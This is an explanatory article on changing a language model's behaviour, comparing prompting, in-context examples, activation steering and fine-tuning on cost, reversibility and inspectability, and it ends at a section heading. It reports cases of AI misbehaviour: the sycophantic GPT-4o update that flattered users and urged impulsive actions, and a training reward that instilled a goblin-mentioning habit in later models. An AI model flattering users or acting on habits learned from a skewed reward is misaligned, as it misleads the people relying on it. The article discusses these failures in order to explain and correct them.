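# Prompting before fine-tuning: the case for trying cheap changes to a model's behaviour before costly ones

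## Four ways to change how a language model behaves

Prompting before fine-tuning is a rule of thumb for developers who build products on large language models. A developer who wants a model to behave differently, for instance to give franker feedback, can write it instructions, show it examples, alter its internal state while it runs, or train it further. The rule is to try the first three methods before further training. Judging the rule requires knowing what each method does to the model and how much of the effect lasts.

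A large language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes a loop: the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, adds it, and predicts again from the longer text. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token from that list. Two things determine the probabilities. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that training has fixed and that stay the same from one user to the next. The context is whatever text the model has in front of it: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, its own replies so far. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the context and $y$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

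$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer that comes before it. Between the context and the probabilities come the activations, long lists of numbers that the network works out for each token, layer by layer. So a developer can intervene in the context, in the activations or in the weights.

After its first training on raw text, a model can continue a pirate's monologue as readily as a doctor's letter. Its makers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. A model's persona is the character it shows in its answers, whether that character comes from a prompt, steering or training. The default persona is the assistant character that appears when nobody has assigned another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located the default persona in the activations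 of three models. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. The default persona lay almost at one end of that direction, near roles such as reviewer and consultant, while bards and ghosts lay at the other. They could test only one of the models without its chat training, and they found nearly the same directions in that version, which suggests that chat training picks out a character from material the model already has. A model can also adopt a persona only partly. When told to act as a lawyer, a model would typically offer legal advice but still introduce itself as a language model.

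Suppose the default persona flatters users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A user pastes in a business plan for a café that commits 60 per cent of expected takings to rent, and asks for an opinion. The assistant calls the plan inspiring, but the developer wants it to mention the rent.

### Changing the context

The simplest remedy is a system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Here it might read: "Give your honest assessment. Name the most serious weakness first. Do not praise work out of politeness." This changes nothing in the network. Models of this kind use a mechanism called attention to process each token using information from other tokens in the text, including those in the system prompt. When the model chooses the first word of its reply, "honest" and "weakness" are among its inputs, and if the prompt works, "inspiring"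 is a less probable choice than it would be without the prompt. A model follows a system prompt well only if its makers have trained it to follow instructions.

To prompt a model, the developer needs only a text box or the equivalent field in a programming interface. The model retains nothing when the conversation ends, so the application stores the prompt and supplies it again for the next user. If somebody deletes the prompt, the next conversation opens with the default persona.

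In-context examples are sample exchanges that the developer puts in the prompt for the model to imitate. Instead of describing candour, or in addition, the developer might show a clumsy poem with a reply that identifies the clumsy line, then a weak job application with a reply that explains why it would fail. Access and persistence are the same as for the system prompt, and the weights again don't change. Türkoğlu describes experiments with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, in which prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples. Accuracy on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA rose from 64.3 per cent without examples to 71.2 per cent with them.

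Those experiments did not settle whether the examples taught GPT-3 unfamiliar tasks or helped it recognise tasks from its training. The second explanation seems more natural for candour. The model's training data presumably included many harsh book reviews, so the developer only needs to indicate that a harsh review is welcome, not teach the model what one sounds like.

### Changing the activations

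Activation steering means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations while it generates text, to push it towards a trait. At a chosen layer the software replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

where $v$ is a list of numbers of the same length as $h$ that represents the trait, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Developers usually obtain $v$ by comparing activations from text that shows the trait with activations from text that lacks it. When Lu and colleagues steered their models, they added the vector at a middle layer, at every token, and scaled it to the average size of the activations there.

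For the café assistant, $v$ would point away from flattery, but it need not be derived from examples of flattery. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, also reduced sycophancy in two models, although their strength still had to be tuned for the task. A developer can halve $\alpha$ and check the result, but there is no known way to exactly halve the strength of a prompt such as "be honest".

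Steering requires running code inside the model's computation, which a developer can't do through a text box. In practice, the developer has to host a model whose weights are public or find a provider that offers steering as a control. A small file containing $v$ remains after the conversation ends. Steering doesn't change the weights, so once the software stops adding the vector, new conversations run on the original model.

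Best-of-N sampling, which interferes with none of the three places, draws several answers to the same message, scores them and keeps the best.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The developer supplies the data and needs either the model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service. If the training works, the assistant is then candid in every conversation without a system prompt, until someone restores the earlier weights.

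In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the data are example responses for the model to imitate. Someone writes the frank reply to the café plan, and frank replies to many other messages, and training adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. For one example the quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

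Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the written reply, $T$ its length in tokens and $p_\theta$ the probability under the current weights $\theta$. The logarithm is natural. Training averages this loss over the whole data set. According to *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 for the correct next token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165. The sum usually covers only the reply's tokens, because the model is given the prompt in use and doesn't need to predict it.

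This formula includes just the good reply, so the flattering one loses probability only because probabilities must add up to one. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a model trained this way will replicate the features it finds in the data, so if all the frank replies happen to be curt, the developer should expect the model to be curt too.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) brings the bad reply in. The developer supplies pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a loss that is easiest to read in two steps. The first measures how far training has moved a response $y$:

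$$\Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second compares that movement for the two responses in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The symbols are less forbidding one at a time:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the data set, $x$ a prompt in it, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs, so the loss is an average over the data set.
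- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$. It is the $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ of the earlier formulas under another name.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that governs how closely the model keeps to the reference.

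$\Delta(y)$ is positive if the response $y$ has become more probable since training began, and negative if it has become less probable. The loss is lower when $\Delta(y)$ is larger for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

The formula descends from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a grader or a trained "reward model" scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With human preferences as the source of the scores, the usual aim is to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ while paying a penalty, of weight $\beta$, for straying from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the model $\pi^*$ that best meets this aim satisfies

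$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Computing $Z(x)$ would be very expensive, but two answers to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. The difference that remains is the expression inside $\sigma$. The developer can therefore train on the pairs directly, with no reward model and no fresh answers to generate along the way.

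For the café plan, the preferred response $y_w$ points out the rent and the rejected response $y_l$ calls the plan inspiring. With invented numbers, the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −42 and −38, so the flattering response is about 55 times as likely as the candid one ($e^{4}\approx 55$). The model in training starts out identical to the reference, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both responses and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx 0.69$. Some way into training, the log-probabilities are −40 and −43, so $\Delta$ is 2 for the candid response and −5 for the flattering one. With $\beta=0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(2-(-5))=0.7$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.7)\approx 0.40$. The candid response is now about 20 times as likely as the flattering one.

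A high $\beta$ keeps the model near its old behaviour because each pair loses its influence sooner, as the same numbers show. In the gradient, the rule by which training adjusts the weights, each pair's contribution is multiplied by a factor $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the expression just computed. This factor was 0.5 at the start and is now about 0.33, so the pair still affects the weights. With $\beta=1$, $z$ would be 7 and the factor about 0.0009, so the pair would have almost no further effect. OpenAI's guide suggests starting with a value around 1, but uses 0.1 in its own demonstration.

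Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. Suppose training had produced log-probabilities of −44 and −47. The gap would still be 7 and the loss still 0.40, but the candid reply would be about seven times less likely than before training. The lost probability would have gone to other replies that nobody wrote down or ranked. This may be one reason to do some SFT first, as OpenAI recommends in its guide, though the reason given there is more stable training. According to the guide, DPO needs thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, but the amount varies by case.

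Both SFT and DPO can store their result in a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights that a developer can save, attach and remove separately. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0+BA$. If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ very small. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a width found in GPT-3, a full update would contain about 151 million numbers. With $r=4$, the two thin matrices contain 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. For GPT-3, using $r=4$ and adapting only two kinds of matrix reduced the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$ so that the model runs at its usual speed, and subtract it later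 to recover the original. Training an adapter is still fine-tuning, because the model computes with different weights while the adapter is attached.

### A tone, a rule or a disposition

"Make the assistant candid" can express three different wishes, and the developer may not have noticed which one it is.

A tone is a way of wording things. Candour as a tone means plain sentences, few compliments and little padding, and a reader can usually judge it from a single reply. In the demonstration in OpenAI's guide, a fictional company wants its support assistant to have the opposite tone, friendly and enthusiastic, and an automated grader scores each reply from 0 to 4, partly on its exclamation marks and emoji.

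A rule specifies what the model must do in a given situation, such as giving the correct total in the first paragraph when the figures in a plan do not add up. Each reply either follows the rule or breaks it. Averages are less informative for rules, because a single breach in a thousand conversations could cost somebody money.

A disposition is a tendency that holds even in situations nobody foresaw. A disposition to candour, for example, would hold when the user insists for the third time that the wrong total is right, or when a manager asks for a summary of a troubled project and plainly hopes to hear that it is healthy. It would also hold when a man asks an hour before a funeral whether his eulogy is any good, though candour there probably calls for more tact than the system prompt above allows. The developer cannot specify a disposition by listing cases, because the cases that matter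 are the ones missing from the list. The best available test is to try the assistant in situations that neither the prompt nor the training data covered, and to infer from those how it would behave in others.

A blunt tone, obedience to a rule and a disposition to be candid can easily occur separately. "The plan is sound. Open the café." is blunt but still flattery. An assistant with a rule to name one weakness can comply by criticising something trivial, such as the font. An assistant that writes gently and at length, and doesn't mention the rent, the most serious weakness, until its second paragraph, lacks the blunt tone and breaks the rule "most serious weakness first", but it may well have the disposition.

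OpenAI's demonstration builds its 500 pairs from ten seed questions about topics such as deliveries, returns and payment, and holds back 50 of the pairs for testing. A high score on those 50 would be decent evidence about the assistant's tone, but very little evidence about how it responds when a customer asks whether the product is worth buying.

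## The argument for trying the cheap methods first, and what they cost

Whether the developer wants a tone, a rule or a disposition, they have to pick a method to start with. The case for starting with the context or the activations runs like this:

1. Prompts, in-context examples and steering cost less than fine-tuning.
2. They are easier to undo.
3. They are easier to inspect. Anyone on the team can read a prompt, and nobody can read a change to a few billion weights.
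4. They leave the weights alone, so they can't damage what the model does well elsewhere.
5. They often produce the behaviour the developer wants.
6. So the developer should exhaust them before fine-tuning.

The reasons to prefer a cheap method that works are that it costs little, is easy to undo and inspect, and leaves the weights unchanged. These advantages matter little if the method fails, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that cheap methods often suffice. The premises also support only trying a prompt first, while the word "exhaust" in the conclusion suggests continuing until no cheap option is left, and there is always another prompt to write.

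Most of these premises appeared in the documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2025 Anthropic gave customers ten reasons to consider prompting over fine-tuning. Prompting needs no high-end hardware and little or no labelled data, and it shows results almost at once, whereas fine-tuning can take hours or days. Prompts are readable, they usually carry over to the next version of a model, and they avoid "catastrophic forgetting", in which a fine-tuned model loses general knowledge. By September 2026 the list was no longer in Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview*. Anthropic now asks customers to have success criteria, a way to test against them and a draft prompt before they try to improve it, and it warns that prompting is not the best fix for every failure. The list's removal doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic has retracted the ten reasons, but it offered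 them as advice, without experiments to support them.

### An order for research

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, AI alignment researcher Ethan Perez sets out his full sequence of steps for getting a model to do something as quickly as possible. He advises skipping a step only for a very strong reason.

He starts "zero-shot", with instructions and no examples. He sends 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat window and rewrites the prompt to prevent the mistakes he sees. Then he adds between one and ten excellent examples by hand. If that falls short, he finds a source of labelled data and puts as many examples into the prompt as will help, perhaps filling the context. Next he tries best-of-N sampling, using another model or a reward model to score the outputs. He turns to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only after these steps, and reinforcement learning is generally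 a last resort because it takes more time and computing and needs more complicated code.

Perez argues for trying the quickest methods first because researchers learn faster that way. He cites another researcher, Jacob Steinhardt, who advises people to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". A single message to a chatbot can settle a question that would otherwise take a training run, and Perez estimates that a researcher who always tests ideas in the quickest way can learn at least ten times as much in the same time. Quick methods can also reveal problems before slower ones begin. Best-of-N shows what high-scoring answers look like, so a researcher can discover that the scoring is faulty before spending days on reinforcement learning with it.

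Steering isn't on the list. Perez says his kind of research excludes interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, so the omission is not a judgement on steering.

The order in which developers try methods on a prototype may not suit a deployed product. A prototype has to work a few hundred times for a researcher who wants it to work, while a deployed assistant may have to work a million times for people who don't care whether it does, some of whom will try to break it. Deployment also changes the costs. Perez calls 8 samples all right for best-of-N and 100 great. That is a small expense in an experiment, but a product that generates 100 samples per reply pays for 100 replies and delivers one. Filling the context with examples also adds to running costs, because the developer pays for them at every message.

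The model developers give similar advice to people building products. Google Cloud tells customers to start with prompting and move on to fine-tuning if they need better performance or have recurring errors to fix. In *Model optimization*, OpenAI advises developers to write tests first, then a prompt, and to fine-tune only "for some use cases". It adds that prompting may be all they need.

OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* makes a more guarded case for prompting first. It describes prompting as typically the best place to start, partly because it forces the developer to decide what a good answer is. But it objects to guides that present a straight line from prompting to fine-tuning, because the methods solve different problems. If the model lacks a fact, the developer should supply it. If the tone is wrong or the format keeps changing, the developer should work on the model's behaviour,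 through clearer instructions and examples or through fine-tuning. On this view, a failed prompt is mainly useful for showing what kind of problem the developer has, and the developer may then be able to skip several of the methods in between.

OpenAI doesn't always try methods in the order it recommends. Its DPO demonstration with the cheerful support assistant started with a model whose system prompt was only "You are a customer-support assistant." That model already averaged 2.5 out of 4 for enthusiasm, above the pass mark of 2. The obvious simpler alternative to DPO was a system prompt describing the brand's voice, which OpenAI had already used to write the preferred replies.

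### When trying the prompt first pays

Suppose that method $i$ costs $c_i$ to try and passes the developer's test with probability $p_i$, independently of the other methods, and that the developer stops at the first pass. With two methods, $i$ and $j$, the developer always pays for the first and pays for the second only if the first fails. Trying $i$ first is cheaper when

$$c_i+(1-p_i)\,c_j \;<\; c_j+(1-p_j)\,c_i \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{c_i}{p_i}<\frac{c_j}{p_j}$$

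The same rule works for ordering a longer list of methods. Swapping two adjacent methods doesn't change the chance that both fail, so it doesn't change what the developer expects to spend on the others.

As an invented example, suppose a prompt costs 1 unit and passes half the time, while fine-tuning costs 50 and always passes. Dividing cost by the chance of passing gives 2 for the prompt and 50 for fine-tuning, so the prompt goes first. If fine-tuning is used only when the prompt fails, the expected cost is $1+0.5\times 50=26$, compared with 50 for fine-tuning straight away. The prompt is worth trying first as long as its chance of passing is above 1 in 50.

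Under the rule, steering's place in the order depends on whether the developer already runs the model on their own machines. If they do, steering might cost 5 and pass 30 per cent of the time, a ratio of cost to pass rate of about 17. That puts it between the prompt and the fine-tune, and adding it lowers the expected cost from 26 to 21. If the developer would first have to move the whole product to a model they can host, steering might cost 60, which raises the ratio to 200 and puts steering after the fine-tune.

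So far every pass has counted as a success. A false pass is a method that meets the developer's test and then fails in real use. Let $q$ be the probability that trying the prompt gives a false pass, and $H$ the resulting damage, including complaints, repairs and the cost of switching methods late. With $H=500$, prompting first costs $26+500q$ on average. Training costs 50 if it never gives a false pass, so prompting first costs more than training once $q$ exceeds $24/500$, or 4.8 per cent. Since the prompt passes the test half the time, this threshold means that about one in ten passing prompts fails in real use.

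It is generous to training to assume that it never gives a false pass. Call its own probability $q_T$, write $P$ for the prompt and $T$ for training, and prompting first pays while

$$q \;<\; \frac{p_P\,c_T-c_P}{H}+p_P\,q_T$$

With the numbers above, the limit is 4.8 per cent plus half of $q_T$. If 4 per cent of fine-tunes pass falsely, the limit rises to 6.8 per cent. Dividing both sides by $p_P$ shows that, among prompts that pass the test, the share that later fail may exceed the share for fine-tunes by up to 9.6 percentage points. With damage of 5,000 instead of 500, the permitted gap shrinks to about 1 point. When a failure is expensive enough, the price of the method hardly matters and the developer should choose the more reliable one. OpenAI similarly tells developers in its accuracy guide to work out what a failure costs them before they discuss accuracy.

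Experiments would be needed to show whether prompts produce more false passes than fine-tuning does. Developers tend to test with short, friendly conversations, so they can miss a prompt that stops working when a user contradicts it or loses its effect over a hundred messages. A fine-tuned model can also pass falsely, by doing well on held-back examples that closely resemble its training data.

### What "exhaust" can mean

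The independence assumption is the weakest part of this model, because methods often fail for the same reason. If a language model can't reliably add up the figures in a business plan, neither a system prompt about candour nor fine-tuning on frank replies will make it spot the wrong total. If the developer can't say what candour is, both the prompt and the training data will be vague.

With only two methods, correlation between their failures doesn't change the order, because the only probability that affects the expected cost is the chance that the first one fails. It does affect whether to continue after a failure. A prompt's failure can be a sign that training would fail too, and learning that for 1 before spending 50 is another reason to prompt first. With three or more methods, the order can change as well. After one prompt fails, another prompt is probably less likely to work than originally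 estimated, so a method that works differently may become the better one to try next.

When prompting improves a model's behaviour, that can also show a developer that fine-tuning is likely to help. OpenAI's accuracy guide describes using GPT-4 to correct Icelandic sentences, scored out of 100 by overlap with the right answer. The model scored 62 with instructions alone and 70 with three examples added. OpenAI took the rise as a sign that the model already had the knowledge and needed more practice in the behaviour, so it fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, which raised the score to 87. This was an old model and a task with right answers, so it's weak evidence about personas.

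Correlation is also the reason "exhaust" needs a stopping rule. If every rewritten prompt had a fresh 50 per cent chance, the developer should never stop rewriting. Suppose instead that some prompt could satisfy three wishes in four, and that for those wishes each attempt works two times in three. No prompt will ever satisfy the remaining wish. The first attempt still has a 50 per cent chance. But each failure makes it more likely that the wish is the hopeless kind: the odds that a prompt could work start at 3 to 1 and fall by a factor of three each time. The chance that the next attempt works therefore goes from 50 per cent to 33, 17, 7, 2.4 and 0.8. An attempt costs 1 and saves 50 if it works, so it's worth making while

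$$p_{\text{next}}>\frac{c_P}{c_T}=2\%$$

On these invented figures, the developer should make five attempts and then train. Other figures would give a different limit, but there would always be one, so "exhaust the cheap methods" can reasonably mean "stop when the next attempt is no longer worth making".

False passes reduce the number of attempts worth making, because each attempt against the same test is another chance to pass by luck. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of a false pass that does damage of 500, its expected cost rises from 1 to 6. The fourth attempt, which saves 3 or 4 on average, is then not worth making. A developer who wants to keep rewriting the prompt should hold back a second test and use it once, on the version they intend to ship.

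### Where the prompt costs more

The 1 and the 50 include the cost of getting a method to work but not the cost of running it. Prompting is at a disadvantage in running costs because the provider charges for the system prompt and examples again with every message. A fine-tuned model may need neither, which is why both OpenAI and Google give shorter prompts as a reason to fine-tune.

Providers have narrowed this gap with prompt caching. The provider stores its computation for the opening part of a prompt and charges much less for that part when the next call opens with the same text. In late November 2026 OpenAI charged $2.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, $0.10 for cached ones, and $2.50 to write text to the cache for 30 minutes. Caching is therefore cheaper with as few as two calls in the half hour ($2.60 per million tokens of prompt, against $4.00 without caching). The saving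 depends on the opening text staying identical, so Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* advises putting the system prompt first and the growing conversation after it.

Some providers also charge more for running a tuned model, and a developer has to set this surcharge against the tokens saved. Let $s$ be the number of prompt tokens that fine-tuning makes unnecessary, and $a_s$ the price the developer pays for each of them, cached or not. Let the rest of the call contain $m$ input tokens and $o$ output tokens, at the base model's prices $a$ and $b$. If a tuned model costs $k$ times as much to run as its base, the saving per call is

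$$D = s\,a_s-(k-1)(m\,a+o\,b)$$

and a fine-tune that costs $F$ more than the prompt to develop repays the difference after

$$N=\frac{F}{D}$$

calls. If $D$ is zero or negative, it never does. A call here is one reply, so a conversation of ten replies counts as ten.

For the candid assistant, suppose that the system prompt and examples take up 2,000 tokens, the user's message 500 and the reply 300. OpenAI's list price for training GPT-4.1 mini is $5.00 per million tokens, so one pass over 500 examples of 800 tokens each costs $2. Most of the cost is labour. If someone paid $30 an hour spends five minutes on each of the 500 replies, the data costs $1,250, and another 25 hours of reading the tuned model's answers costs $750. The total is about $2,000.

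According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, a tuned Gemini model costs the same to run as its base through the global service and 1.5 times as much in a specific region. Gemini 3.5 Flash's global prices per million tokens are $1.50 for input, $0.15 for cached input and $9.00 for output, and its regional prices are 10 per cent higher. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini* lists prices of $0.40 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $1.60 for output, and OpenAI charges double for a tuned version.

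| Model and terms | Saving per call, prompt not cached | Calls to repay $2,000 | Saving per call, prompt cached | Calls to repay $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, global (no surcharge) | $0.0030 | 670,000 | $0.0003 | 6.7 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, regional (1.5 times) | $0.0014 | 1.4 million | −$0.0016 | never |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2 times) | $0.00012 | 17 million | −$0.00048 | never |

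The columns for a cached prompt are the realistic ones. A product that makes 670,000 calls a year averages about 76 an hour, which will keep the prompt in the cache most of the time. If traffic is patchy, Google will store a 2,000-token prompt for about a fifth of a cent an hour, or less than $18 a year. So a product with enough traffic to recover the cost of fine-tuning generally doesn't need it, because the same traffic keeps its prompt cached. On GPT-4.1 mini, dropping the prompt would save money only if the prompt were longer than 6,800 tokens.

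These figures are sensitive to $F$. The developer can have the model write the training examples for a few dollars and pay people just to check them, but this requires a prompt that already produces good replies. $F$ is then about $750, and the 6.7 million calls become 2.5 million. Some of the checking would be needed anyway, because a prompt has to be tested too.

Fine-tuning makes more economic sense when it lets a small model replace a large one. In OpenAI's Icelandic example, the older and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 78 after fine-tuning, 8 points more than GPT-4 with three examples. At the prices that apply from December 2026, a call to Google's large Gemini 4 Argon with the 2,000-token prompt cached costs $0.0084, while the same reply from a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash without that prompt costs about $0.0035. The saving repays $2,000 after roughly 400,000 calls. This only counts as a saving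 if the small model can't do the job with a prompt, so the developer should try that first.

The amount of data needed varies with the method. OpenAI suggests starting SFT with 50 or more examples, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. Preference data costs more because each example needs two replies and a judgement between them. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends doing SFT first, so the developer pays for two training runs, and Google bills the prompt's tokens twice in the preference run. Reinforcement learning, Perez's last resort, costs even more. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices o4-mini training at $100 per hour, which would buy 20 million tokens of SFT on GPT-4.1 mini.

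### Retirement, and who still offers fine-tuning

A hosted fine-tune lasts only as long as the model underneath it. GPT-4.1 mini has the date 14 April 2025 in its full name, and OpenAI will shut it down 21 months later, on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned version. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the same day. It gave notice on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. A developer may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown by asking OpenAI's sales team. If a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash also lasted 21 months, it would need about 320,000 calls a month to recover $2,000 of upfront spending through savings over a cached prompt.

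The next round of fine-tuning should cost less, because the developer still has the training examples and pays mainly for a new run and another week or so of checking. A prompt may also need work when the model changes. Anthropic told customers in 2025 that prompts usually work across versions without changes, but OpenAI warns that behaviour changes between model versions and families, and that different models may need different prompting. Both methods need retesting on a new model, but fine-tuning also requires the provider to offer training on it.

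Access to fine-tuning can lapse when a provider replaces its models. In a forum post titled *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer described running a product on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on 17 June 2026. At the time of the post, Google didn't offer supervised fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. It has since added at least some support, as its current instructions include sample code for tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash.

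OpenAI is withdrawing its self-service fine-tuning. According to the software vendor Tessl, in 2025 OpenAI was recommending fine-tuning to large companies as the "tailored option". On 7 May 2026 it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. A GPT-4.1 mini model trained on the last permitted day will be available for a little over a week.

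Some customers will feel the loss of fine-tuning. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one of them said they had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create a character because a prompt and retrieved documents hadn't given it a consistent personality. This is a single complaint with no test to support it, but it describes the kind of case in which cheap methods would not be enough.

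Prompting a newer model can also cost less than running an older, fine-tuned one. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, as the replacement for GPT-4.1 mini. With the full 2,000-token prompt and no caching, the candid assistant's reply costs $0.0004 on Luna, less than a third of the roughly $0.0014 it costs on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini without the prompt. This assumes Luna doesn't write far more tokens per answer.

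Google withdrew fine-tuning from its simpler developer interface in May 2025, according to its *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, but still sells it on its cloud platform. In late November 2026, customers there could choose supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The platform also offers fine-tuning for models with public weights, such as Llama 3.1, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers both LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning for them.

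A developer who uses a model with public weights does not depend on a provider's timetable. An adapter trained on a downloaded model works for as long as the developer keeps a copy of that model and pays for machines to run it. The developer can also steer the model cheaply, whereas developers new to OpenAI's hosted models can neither steer nor fine-tune them.

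## Whether prompts are easier to undo and to inspect

Deleting a system prompt, detaching a LoRA adapter and reloading the weights saved before training all restore the earlier model exactly. Prompts therefore have no advantage if "easier to undo" means only that the old behaviour can come back. The methods differ in what the developer has to do to restore the model and what they must have saved.

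| Method | How the developer undoes it | What must still exist |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or in-context examples | Delete the text or paste back the old version | A copy of the old text |
| Activation steering | Set the strength $\alpha$ to zero | Nothing extra |
| LoRA adapter on the developer's machines | Detach it | The base model |
| Full fine-tune on the developer's machines | Load the earlier weights | A saved file as large as the model |
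| Fine-tune hosted by a provider | Put the base model's name back in the request | The provider's continued service of that base model |

For a small product, each of these takes minutes at most. None of them repairs a conversation already under way, because replies the model gave under the old prompt or weights stay in the context and act as examples of the behaviour the developer has just removed.

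Prompts make it easier to undo only part of a change. A developer who dislikes one instruction out of ten can delete it and keep the other nine. Training combines everything in the data into the same weights, so removing one lesson usually means discarding all of them or retraining on different data.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI undid an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

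OpenAI released the update between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the update was clearly causing problems, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so 24 hours is probably near the longest a rollback takes.

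The prompt therefore helped a day or two sooner than the rollback, in an incident that lasted about five days. Most of the delay came because OpenAI hadn't noticed the problem. Before the launch, the model had done well in automated tests and trial users had liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. A prompt that caused the same behaviour could have gone unnoticed for just as long. The rollback also presumably removed the improvements to memory and data along with the flattery.

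### A habit that outlived its prompt

Training becomes much harder to undo once its results have passed into other models. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt and its own reward in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in ChatGPT's other responses.

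OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025. In March 2026 it retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then dealt with the problem in Codex, its coding agent, by adding an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the instruction also banned mentions of raccoons and pigeons, and that it appeared twice.

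Deleting the Nerdy prompt ended the persona but left the habit in the model's weights. A developer can fully undo fine-tuning by returning to the earlier model, provided nobody has used the tuned model's answers to train another one. Likewise, removing a prompt fully undoes its effects only if nobody has trained a model on answers given under it.

### When anyone can change the prompt

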